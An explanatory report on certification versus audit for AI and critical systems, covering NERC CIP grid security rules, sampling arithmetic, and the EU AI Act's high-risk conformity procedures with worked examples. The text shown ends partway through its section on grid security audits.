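# Certification and audit as ways of assuring AI and critical systems in the European Union and North America

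## What a certificate and an audit each establish

Regulators and buyers use two main procedures, certification and audit, to find out whether a safety-critical or AI system meets the rules that apply to it. To certify a product, an assessor compares its design, documentation and test results with a list of requirements, usually before it goes on sale. An audit examines an organisation's conduct over some past period. The auditor goes through the organisation's records, often interviews its staff, and judges whether it did what the rules required. The European Union, the United States and Canada all use both procedures but combine them differently.

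On the electricity grid, the same piece of equipment can be subject to both certification and audit. A protective relay, for example, measures the current and voltage on a power line and trips a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. One such relay, the Siemens SIPROTEC 5 7SL87, has an *IEC 61850 Certificate Level A1* from DNV, a testing and certification company. IEC 61850 is the international standard for how equipment in a substation exchanges data. The certificate applies to firmware version V09.71 and a single hardware configuration. DNV found only that the relay "has not been shown to be non-conforming" to the standard. The certificate does not cover cybersecurity.

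Now suppose an American utility installs the relay in an important substation. The utility must comply with *CIP-007-6*, a mandatory security standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the rules for the continent's high-voltage grid. At least once every 35 days, the utility must evaluate newly released security patches. Within 35 days of each evaluation, it must install the patches that apply, or write or revise a dated plan for dealing with the weaknesses they fix. It must also log security events such as failed logins, as far as the equipment allows. If the relay can be reached over a network from outside the substation, the utility must close unneeded network ports where technically feasible. The utility can show auditors a list of open ports or an export from its patch-management software with installation dates, but DNV's certificate doesn't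 help it show that it has met any of these requirements.

Certification and audit can both be done correctly and still leave a gap in assurance. A patch released the day after one evaluation can wait 35 days for the next evaluation and another 35 for installation, so a utility with a clean audit may run a relay with a known vulnerability for ten weeks, or longer under a mitigation plan. Installing the patch creates a different problem, because the relay then runs firmware that the certificate doesn't name, and a utility that patches promptly reaches that point sooner. An earlier certificate with the same title, DNV's *IEC 61850 Certificate Level A1*, covers the same type of relay at firmware V08.82, so DNV has had to repeat the certification at least once.

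### Five questions to ask of either

Five questions separate the two procedures, and they work for any of the regimes that regulators have built since.

| Question | The relay's certificate | The utility's audit |
|---|---|---|
| What does the assessor examine? | One design, at one firmware and hardware version | The utility's conduct: patching, ports, logs |
| When? | Normally before anyone relies on the relay | Afterwards, looking back over a period |
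| Against what? | Listed parts of IEC 61850 | NERC's mandatory standards |
| Who does it? | DNV, independent of maker and buyer | NERC or a regional body acting for it |
| What follows from a failure? | No certificate, and probably no sale | A violation to correct, perhaps a penalty; the relay usually stays in service |

Buyers ask for DNV's certificate. A certification regime in the full legal sense goes further by barring anyone from selling or using a product until a fixed file of documents and test results shows that it conforms. An audit regime lets the organisation keep operating, and an assessor later examines its records, people and systems to judge whether it followed the rules.

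The length of the period an audit covers matters a good deal. NERC's *CIP-010-5*, a standard on changes to the configuration of grid computers, requires companies to keep evidence for three calendar years. If the last audit was longer ago than that, the auditor may ask for other evidence covering the whole gap. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved this standard and ten others in March 2026 in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). A certificate may have an expiry date, but the evidence for it comes from one moment.

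A requirement can be so loose that meeting it establishes very little, whichever procedure the regulator has chosen. Under the port rule in NERC's standard, for example, the utility itself determines which ports it needs, and if a device has no means of closing a port, the open port counts as needed. An auditor can confirm that the utility has followed this rule without learning whether an intruder could get in through that port.

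### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

The international vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, which defines terms for a series of standards on testing, inspection and certification. Its broadest term is conformity assessment. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes explain this as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be almost anything, such as a product, an organisation, a person or a dataset. Kuch and Kirmes both work at DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, and their account is rather confident.

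An assessment follows a fixed series of steps. The assessor selects what to examine, which may involve drawing a sample, and then gathers facts, a step called determination. Someone then reviews those facts, decides whether they suffice, and issues a statement called the attestation. If the attestation is to stay valid for years, the assessor returns at intervals for surveillance.

Testing, inspection and audit are ways of carrying out the fact-gathering step. A test measures a characteristic by a set procedure, such as how many milliseconds a relay takes to send a trip signal. Inspection means examining a thing to decide whether it conforms, and it leaves more room for professional judgement than a test does. An audit gathers information and compares it with requirements, typically for how an organisation runs itself. Certification belongs to the last step. It is an attestation by a third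 party, someone independent of both the maker (the first party) and the customer (the second). The state can be any of these parties or have authority over them all. When a public authority itself approves a representative design, and the approval covers every unit built to it, lawyers call this type approval.

Certification and audit overlap considerably. An audit is a way of finding things out, and a certificate is a statement that someone may issue at the end. Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) use the words this way in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*. Kuch and Kirmes expect certifiers of AI products to rely on audits and inspections, and in some cases on laboratory tests. The outside assessment available under the EU AI Act includes an audit of the provider's quality system. Auditors in turn spend much of their time reading documents, including certificates.

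Certification in the strict sense comes from a third party, so "self-certification" is a contradiction in terms. Kuch and Kirmes write "self-declaration" instead. But "self-certification" is a well-established term for a maker's own legal declaration, without prior outside approval, that its product conforms, and it covers a very large share of the products sold in Europe. CE marking, which makers put on products covered by many EU laws, is such a declaration. Some products need an independent body's approval before the maker may apply the mark, but many others carry the same mark without any outside check.

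Certifiers are themselves checked through accreditation, which is formal recognition that a certification body, laboratory or inspector is competent and impartial. In Europe, each accreditation body has government authority to grant this recognition, and the final check is peer review among the accreditation bodies. Accreditation is partly meant to help trade. Kuch and Kirmes point out that it lets one country accept another's results, which spares companies a second round of tests. An accredited certifier can still pass a bad product, because accreditation covers the certifier and not the product. It makes such errors less likely only to the extent that incompetence or bias would have caused them.

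### Certificates for products and certificates for organisations

A product certificate, like the one for the Siemens relay, covers a product, while a management-system certificate records that an organisation has the required processes in place. The main management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company sets objectives for its AI systems, assesses their risks and monitors them. A company can hold this certificate and still sell a bad model, because the certifier does not have to judge whether any particular model is good.

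Some certificates also cover a single process. The certification company exida has certified the process that Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, an American relay maker, uses to develop secure products, at maturity level 3 under the standard IEC 62443-4-1. By its own terms, the certificate applies to the development process "at the time of evaluation". A buyer can learn from it how Schweitzer works, but needs other evidence about the relay itself.

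The distinction matters more for AI than for relays. Kuch and Kirmes argue that certifiers can assess simple, rule-based AI systems directly, with some reliability, but can assess complex ones such as deep neural networks only indirectly. Nobody has settled how much bias in a dataset is too much or what score makes a model "robust", so two laboratories cannot be expected to reach the same verdict. Kuch and Kirmes therefore turn to management systems, because a company that monitors where its model runs and has some control over its inputs and outputs can limit the damage from behaviour that testing did not reveal. They call management-system certificates the "only trust anchor available" for complex models.

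That seems too strong. The argument needs good processes to produce good systems, and the evidence for this link is thin. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a method for outside reviewers to examine both a developer's processes and the resulting system. They assume that the processes shape the system but don't try to establish the causal link, which they say would take long studies across many fields. They tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. This is a reasonable start for a new method, but it leaves open whether a company with better paperwork ships safer AI. If it doesn't, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth much less.

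Kim and colleagues use "audit" in nearly the opposite sense to a grid regulator. In their usage, an audit examines what an AI system produces, mostly after deployment, and is somewhat punitive, while "assurance" covers processes as well as outputs throughout the system's life. They acknowledge that other researchers distinguish the terms differently. A reader who sees the phrase "AI audit" therefore needs to know whether the auditor examined a model's outputs or a company's conduct, because these are very different kinds of work.

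### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two auditors can examine the same company against the same rules and reach different levels of confidence because one did more work. Accountants formally distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for instance that the company complied with the rules in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, often relying on questioning staff and checking the figures for odd patterns, and reports only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest the company had failed to comply.

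Reasonable assurance is high but short of certainty, and because it covers only "material" faults, small ones may remain. It is easy to read too much into limited assurance, because an auditor who barely looked could truthfully write "We found nothing wrong." Professional standards require accountants to do a meaningful amount of work even for limited assurance, but other fields often have no such minimum. For this reason, some proposals for reviewing AI companies borrow the idea of graded levels.

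However, wording alone is a poor guide to how thorough an assessment was. DNV's "not shown to be non-conforming" is worded like limited assurance, but a conformance test for a relay follows a detailed script. Readers also need to know what work the assessor did and how much.

### What a sample can show

Some of this comes down to arithmetic. Auditors rarely read every record. Suppose that a share *p* of a utility's patch records is faulty and that an auditor draws *n* of them at random from a large pile. Each draw turns up a sound record with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one fault is what remains:

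1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of the records are faulty, the auditor needs to check 59 records for a 95% chance of catching at least one faulty one. With 25 records, the auditor would find no faults more than a quarter of the time. Rarer faults require far larger samples, 299 records if 1% are faulty and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

A clean sample of 59 records is decent evidence against widespread neglect but very poor evidence against a single lapse. If a utility has 1,000 records and exactly one is bad, a random sample of 59 will include it about 6% of the time. That may be fine for a regulator who wants to know whether the company takes patching seriously, but an intruder needs only one unpatched relay.

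The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises a fault on sight and draws from a complete list. The second assumption is less reliable, because the list usually comes from the company. If a utility forgot to enter a relay in its inventory, the relay has no patch records, and the auditor will not find it however large the sample. Many auditors therefore walk through the site or pick out records that look risky. Picking by judgement may well find more faults, but the auditor can't then use the formula to estimate how many remain.

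A similar problem in certification is to estimate how often a product might still fail in use after passing all *n* independent laboratory tests. Solving the same expression for *p*, with (1 − *p*)^*n* set to 0.05, gives a failure rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So 300 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above that bound, the product would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time.

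Showing by tests alone that a product fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests. Certifiers of very safe systems therefore can't rely on test results alone, so they also examine the design, the reasoning behind it and how the maker works.

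The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. Repeating one test 300 times on software that always responds the same way gives no more evidence than running it once. Passing 300 simulated faults on a short overhead line is little evidence that a system will handle faults on a long undersea cable. Realistic testing is harder for an AI system because users will type things no tester thought of, and some will be trying to make it fail. Strictly, each new version also resets the count to zero. Engineers often argue, sensibly, that a small change shouldn't invalidate all the old evidence, but that is a judgement about the change that can't be derived from the formula.

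### Where the European and North American habits came from

The history explains why people commonly say that Europe certifies and North America audits, and why that is only partly true.

Before 1985 the European Community tried to write detailed technical specifications into law, one type of product at a time. National governments had to agree unanimously, and progress was very slow. The New Approach, which the Council adopted in May 1985, limited the law to essential requirements, such as that a machine must not injure its operator, and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. A harmonised standard is one written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A maker that follows one gets a legal presumption that its product meets the matching requirements. A maker that does not must show by other means that its product conforms. The Council of the European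 Union still describes current product regulations, such as those on protective equipment and gas appliances, as based on New Approach principles.

In 2008 the EU brought all this together in the New Legislative Framework. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the framework's two founding acts. Decision 768/2008 contains model provisions that lawmakers copy into each product law, so that a toy law and a machinery law work alike. Regulation 765/2008 covers accreditation. It also covered market surveillance, the checking of products already on sale, until a separate regulation took over that role in 2019. The Decision also sets out assessment procedures called modules. Under module A, the maker checks its own product and signs a declaration. Under module H1, a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for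 the purpose, assesses the maker's quality system and the product's design. Lawmakers choose modules for each product law according to risk, as they did for the AI Act.

The framework concentrates on the moment a product first goes on the market, and Europe checks few products after that. In 2024, by Ashton's figures, authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants, or roughly 46,000 across the EU. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports, down from 203 two years before, as imports of cheap parcels surged. In spring 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices on four major online marketplaces. They found that 55% broke the rules, and laboratory tests rated 84% of products dangerous. The authorities had chosen these goods because they expected problems, so the figures are a poor guide to the average product with a CE mark. But they suggest that a seller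 who will almost certainly never meet an inspector has little reason to take the declaration seriously. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a Commission draft law that would centralise enforcement and charge a fee to fund market surveillance.

North American regulators have relied more on what happens after a product goes on sale. Cars are the classic example. Since 1966, American law has required the maker to certify that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and no authority approves the design first. The regulator buys and tests some cars, investigates complaints and can order a recall, and injured people can sue. Canada's system is much the same. This gets new products to buyers quickly and makes the maker pay for mistakes, but it depends on defects coming to light, and someone may get hurt before they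 do.

There are large exceptions on both sides. The United States requires federal approval of an aircraft's design before an airline can fly it, and approval of the highest-risk medical devices before sale. Since 2008 it has also required American makers of children's products to have them tested by an outside laboratory, while a European toy maker that follows the harmonised standards can often declare conformity itself. Europe requires type approval for cars and yearly independent audits for the largest online platforms.

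## High-risk AI under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies the method of European product law to software. It sorts AI systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it or puts it on the market. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it conforms and then apply the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys. The deployer, the party that uses the system, has lighter duties. In July 2026 the EU postponed the start of the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

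As an example of the procedure, suppose a small company sells software that reads job applications, scores each applicant and shows the recruiter a ranked list.

### Deciding whether the tool is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry includes software that filters applications and evaluates candidates, and the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The Commission also lists emotion recognition in workplaces among nine practices that the Act bans. This ban probably also covers software that reads applicants' emotions from video interviews.

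A provider may conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common format, and so poses no significant risk. This exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, for instance by automatically predicting how well they will perform at work. The ranking tool does this, so it is high-risk.

The provider makes this call itself. If it claims the exemption, it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the reasoning. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law that postponed the deadlines, also shortened the database entry. (Its full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.)

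### What the provider has to do and write down

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. Article 9 requires risk management for as long as the product is in use. The provider must list the risks it can foresee, including those from predictable misuse, reduce them, and test the system against thresholds it chose beforehand. An obvious risk for the ranking tool is that it learns from an employer's past hiring to rank women lower.

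Article 10 addresses that risk through requirements for data. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must check them for bias. Checking for bias against disabled applicants requires data on who is disabled, which European data protection law normally prohibits using. The 2026 regulation added Article 4a, which lets the provider use such data when other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

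The tool must also keep automatic logs (Article 12). The provider must give the recruiter instructions that state how accurate the tool is and where it is known to fail (Article 13). The provider must also design the tool so that a person can understand the ranking well enough to overrule it, and must account for people's tendency to trust machines too much (Article 14). Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

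The Act gives no figure for "appropriate", and it is hard to see what such a figure would measure for a tool that ranks job applicants, because there is no definitive answer to who should have got the job. A provider could measure how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but a tool that copied their prejudices would score very well.

Article 17 also requires the company to have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for design, testing, data handling, product changes and incident reports, with named people accountable for them. A small firm may do this on a smaller scale.

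Providers record all of this in the technical documentation (Article 11), the central file of the regime. Annex IV requires the file to describe the system's purpose and version, how the provider built and trained it, where the data came from and what the tests showed, with dated and signed reports. The file must also cover the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, the ways it could cause harm, risk management, the standards applied, changes over the system's life and the plan for monitoring it after sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form that the Commission has to produce. The provider must have the file ready before the first sale and keep it for ten years.

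### From the file to the CE mark

The company then assesses its own product, without any outside party, under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system satisfies Article 17. It reviews its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets Articles 9 to 15. Finally, it checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

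If the company is satisfied that the tool complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity stating that it takes sole responsibility. It applies the CE mark, in digital form for software, and enters itself and the tool in the EU database. Anyone can look up that entry, but the technical file stays with the company unless an authority asks for it.

The company's duties continue after the sale. Article 72 requires it to collect data on how the tool performs in use. It must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that systematically discriminated could count. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, the training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. They can order the company to fix the tool or withdraw it. Fines for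 breaching a provider's obligations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

Which authority supervises an AI system depends partly on who made the underlying model. If the developer of a general-purpose model sold a ranking tool built on that model, the AI Office, a part of the Commission, would supervise it. A small firm that builds on someone else's model answers to its national authority, unless the tool is part of one of the largest online platforms. For the systems the AI Office supervises, the 2026 regulation allows its officials to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. This is auditing in the ordinary sense, but it happens only when the Office decides to carry it out.

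### When an outsider has to check

Under Article 43, providers always carry out the assessment themselves for systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III. These systems include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A European utility could therefore buy an AI system that helps to keep the grid safe without any independent body having assessed it under the AI Act, though other rules may apply.

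Biometrics is the exception. It covers remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics and emotion recognition. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15 may choose between internal control and a notified body. If those standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, it must go to a notified body. (For systems meant for the police or for migration authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.)

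| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Longest certificate | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | None issued | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Four years, if a notified body is used | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards missing or partly applied | A notified body | Four years | 2 December 2027 |
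| AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | Five years, if a notified body is used | 2 August 2028 |

Annex VII sets out the most demanding European procedure for AI, a certification by a notified body with regular audits. The notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where necessary. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can request access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after other ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient. After issuing a certificate, it periodically audits the quality management system.

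Very few providers outside biometrics and regulated products will deal with a notified body, so most certification under the AI Act will consist of the provider's own declaration. Lawmakers explained in the recitals to the 2024 Act that they limited the role of professional certifiers at first because certifiers had experience with product safety but much less with the risks these AI systems pose. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas later, and the 2026 regulation did not change this power.

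### AI inside regulated products

AI in a lift or a medical device is classified by a separate route. For example, a camera system that keeps lift doors from closing on people is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law on lifts provides for third-party assessment of the product. Under the 2026 amendments, software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Software that sends empty lifts to busy floors would probably not count as a safety component.

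The lift maker follows only the procedure in the lift law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Eleven product laws work this way. The 2026 regulation rewrote Article 43(3), which governs this route. The new paragraph adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system, with the follow-up audits from Annex VII. The regulation did not change the rest of Article 43, or Article 44 on certificates.

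Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let a maker do without a notified body if it follows harmonised standards in full. The new paragraph preserves that choice and states that adding high-risk AI does not by itself force a maker to use a notified body. But to keep the choice, the maker must also have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the requirements for the AI. No such set of standards exists yet. If that is still true in August 2028, the maker of a toy with a high-risk AI component will need a notified body even if it follows the toy standards in full.

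The regulation makes some provision for a possible shortage of notified bodies with the right skills. For example, a body that already assesses lifts may assess the AI in them for now, provided that its national authority has checked its independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Designations will also specify kinds of technology, with separate codes for systems that process images, for generative AI and for newer types such as AI agents. This is sensible because experience of assessing lifts does little to prepare a body to assess a neural network.

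Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars, aircraft and some other products. Instead, the EU is to write matching requirements into each sector's own law. Machinery joined this group in July 2026, and the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Certificates, updates and substantial modification

A notified body can renew its certificate after a reassessment, and can suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. The ranking tool never gets a certificate that could expire. The company has to keep its declaration up to date, but it has no fixed deadline for repeating the assessment.

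A system needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications under Article 43(4).

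The company retrains the ranking tool every month on new applications. This should not require a new assessment, because the tool's original file set out how the company would retrain it and which accuracy and bias tests each new version must pass. If the company starts selling the tool to employers who want to decide which staff to dismiss, the tool does need a new assessment, because its purpose has changed.

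The third change, replacing the tool's underlying language model with a newer and better one, is the hard one to assess. If the company planned for this in the original file and set convincing tests, it can argue that the change isn't substantial. Otherwise, the answer depends on whether the swap "affects" compliance, which the company can't know without redoing much of the assessment. A provider under Annex VII must submit changes that could affect compliance to its notified body. Under internal control, the company decides on its own, and it has an obvious interest in finding that the change was minor.

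A fixed file for a system like this gives evidence about the version that the provider tested, on the data it used. Monthly releases would add 48 versions in four years. Suppose each release had a 1% chance of introducing a serious, unnoticed fault. The chance of at least one such fault would then be 1 − 0.99^48, or about 38%. The 1% is invented, and real releases are not independent, but small risks do add up in this way.

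The tool can also get worse even if its code doesn't change. If applicants start using chatbots to write their CVs, the old test data no longer resemble the CVs the tool processes, and the accuracy figure in the file is out of date.

To cover later versions of a system, the Act puts a procedure in the file alongside the test results. A plan that commits the provider to run certain tests on every version, and to block any version that fails, gives an assessor some information about versions that do not exist yet. The plan's value depends on how consistently the provider follows it. Someone has to audit the records for month 31, for example, to find out whether the provider ran the tests that month.

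A provider that depends on another company's model may not learn of every change to it. The amended Article 25 requires the supplier and the provider to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

### The postponement and the missing standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to define words like "appropriate" in terms a provider can test. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025.

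The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but providers were still waiting for most of the standards. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules. Its recitals attribute the postponement to late standards and guidance, and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

Official documents show that the EU adopted the regulation later than 29 May 2026, the date European Parliament Research gives. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) is the text of its vote on 16 June. The Council followed on 29 June, the two presidents signed on 8 July, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

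One standard is now ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that the bodies had published EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. Publication by the standards bodies alone has no legal effect, but the standard became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

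A company that follows EN 18286 can therefore claim a presumption that it meets the quality management duties in Article 17. It gets no such presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which cover the system itself, because the standards for those articles were still in development in October. As a result, Europe has no agreed way yet to show that an AI product is accurate or fair.

How the standards are written is also disputed, because the Act leaves so much open that technical committee members will in effect decide how much bias or error a provider may accept. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to make that work more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

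The postponement may have a lasting effect, because a system already on the market before the new date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If our company launches its ranking tool in November 2027 and then leaves the design alone, the requirements may never apply to it. Most software firms won't be able to leave a design unchanged for long, but the exemption rewards them for keeping old models in service and for describing their updates as small.

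### A trial on a facial emotion recognition system

Because the standards are unfinished, there is little evidence of how self-assessment works in practice. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a self-assessment of the software behind RIOT, an art installation that uses a webcam to detect a visitor's emotion from their face and changes a film in response. The assessment used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that resembles a long questionnaire in six parts: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

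The original software was no longer maintained, so the researchers rebuilt it as a baseline, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. The baseline sorted faces into four emotions and was right about 54% of the time, which was poor but usable on paper, since guessing would give 25%. Testing showed that the model rated all four emotions as almost equally likely nearly every time, a problem the accuracy figure had hidden. Its average confidence in its answers was about 27%. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across the options, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4). The data had no labels for race, gender or age, so nobody could have checked the system for fairness.

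The researchers then trained a larger network on more varied images, and used software to label the faces by demographic group. The new model was right 68% of the time, above their minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 78.7%. It was right 69.8% of the time for women and 66.2% for men. Accuracy by race ranged from nearly 70% for white faces to 62% for African-American ones. Autischer and colleagues judged these gaps acceptable and concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, the only two of its six parts they had time to assess.

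The exercise made the developers look for faults. They found serious ones, and ended up with a better system and more complete documentation. They seem right to conclude that the catalogue is useful as a development tool and that testing finds problems that a review of documents alone can miss.

The pass is less convincing. For people over 70, the model was right only 46% of the time. The researchers could not find more training images of older people and reasoned that this group was not the installation's main audience, though they added that other uses would require a fix. The rise in confidence is also a mixed result, because a model's confidence should ideally match its accuracy, and this one was about 79% confident but 68% accurate. If the confidence figure is an average over all predictions, the new model is overconfident by about ten points, yet the assessment recorded the rise as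 an improvement in reliability. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the test images, since the two versions were tested on different collections.

The researchers chose the threshold, decided which gaps were acceptable and assessed their own work, and an outsider might well have assessed it differently. None of this suggests bad faith, and they published their figures and code, which is more than most companies will do.

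Autischer and colleagues say that their result falls well short of legal conformity. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so passing it gives no presumption of conformity, and completing it is not one of the Act's assessment procedures. A real provider would first have to make sure that the Act does not ban its use of emotion recognition. It would also need a quality management system, the full technical documentation, a monitoring plan and a signed declaration.

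The maker of this system faces a further obstacle because emotion recognition falls under biometrics, where providers can use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards. If the high-risk rules applied today, the maker would legally need a notified body to certify the system, however good its documentation.

### Is self-assessment too weak?

The case against self-assessment is mostly about incentives. A provider decides whether its system is high-risk, what accuracy is appropriate, how much bias is tolerable and whether an update is substantial, and on each question one answer is cheaper than the other. The emotion recognition trial shows how much room there is for judgement even when the assessors have no commercial interest in the result. A company with a launch date and investors will be under more pressure to conclude that its system complies, and no outsider reviews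 its documentation before the tool starts ranking people.

Defenders of the Act reply that the checks should be proportionate to the risk. Outside assessment takes months and costs money, and the cost weighs most on small firms. It would also need many competent assessors, and few exist. It is also unclear how much they would add at the moment. As Kuch and Kirmes pointed out, nobody has settled how much bias is too much, so a notified body would have to make the same judgement calls as the provider, with less knowledge of the product. This is a good argument against sending every Annex III system to a notified body now, but it gets weaker as the standards arrive, which is presumably why the Commission kept the power to change the rule.

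The other reply is that oversight continues after the provider signs the declaration. A provider that signs a false one risks a fine and the loss of its market, and the authorities can demand the data and sometimes the code. These powers are broad in law, but Ashton's figures on how rarely authorities check ordinary goods give little reason to expect many inspections. Reviewing the files for an AI system will also take longer than testing a toy.

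Surveillance of a ranking tool also lacks the usual warning signs. The owner of a toaster that catches fire knows about it and can complain, but an applicant whom the software ranked 140th out of 200 sees at most a rejection email. Each employer sees only its own applicants and may have too few to notice a pattern. The provider could see the pattern across all its customers, and Article 72 requires it to look, but surveillance then depends on the company whose honesty is in question.

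Unlike with toys, authorities will have a list of high-risk systems to sample from, because most providers of Annex III systems must register. Systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers, and those for policing and migration go in a closed part of the EU database. By the same arithmetic as for the utility's patch records, checking about 60 randomly chosen files would probably reveal neglect if it were widespread. Even a small office seems able to do that much, and the chance of being selected might keep other providers careful. These checks would miss providers that never registered, which are probably the most likely to have skipped the rest of the procedure too.

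## Security audits of the North American power grid

Large North American power companies can expect an audit every few years, whereas most providers of high-risk AI in Europe will assess themselves and may never be inspected. The auditors read a company's records, question its staff and look at its equipment to check compliance with the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, NERC's mandatory rules on the cyber and physical security of the high-voltage grid. The patching rule for the relay is one of these rules. NERC didn't write the standards with AI in mind, but power companies now run AI tools on or near the systems the standards protect, and auditors have begun to report on these tools.

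### Who does what

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. Two years later, Congress made reliability standards for the grid mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the industry funds, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a given subject, but it can't write one itself.

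FERC approved the first eight CIP standards in January 2008, and NERC has revised them many times since. The standards bind registered entities, the companies that NERC lists because they own, run or use a significant part of the grid. NERC leaves most monitoring and enforcement to six regional entities, such as Texas RE, which covers most of Texas, and WECC, which covers the western states and part of western Canada. FERC has also led its own audits every year since fiscal year 2016, with staff from NERC and the regional entities taking part, according to FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025).

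FERC has no authority in Canada, where each province decides whether and how to adopt the standards. In Ontario, the grid operator's market rules make them binding. In Quebec and British Columbia, each province's energy regulator adopts them one by one. The same standard can therefore take effect on different dates in the two countries. Monitoring outside the United States depends on agreements with the regulators there, as Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP* explains.

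### Four standards that matter for AI

Under CIP-002, a company lists the computer systems that the grid depends on and rates each one high, medium or low impact. A device counts if its loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. This definition covers an AI program that opens circuit breakers by itself but not one that plans next year's tree trimming. A program that only advises an operator is harder to classify. If operators usually act on its advice within a minute or two, bad advice could do harm well within 15 minutes, but the company could argue that the operator, rather than the program, caused the harm.

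The rating determines which other rules apply. For example, a company with no high- or medium-impact systems is exempt from CIP-010. Most systems on the grid are low impact. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved stronger rules for these systems, such as checks on the identity of remote users, because an attacker could use many low-impact systems in one coordinated attack.

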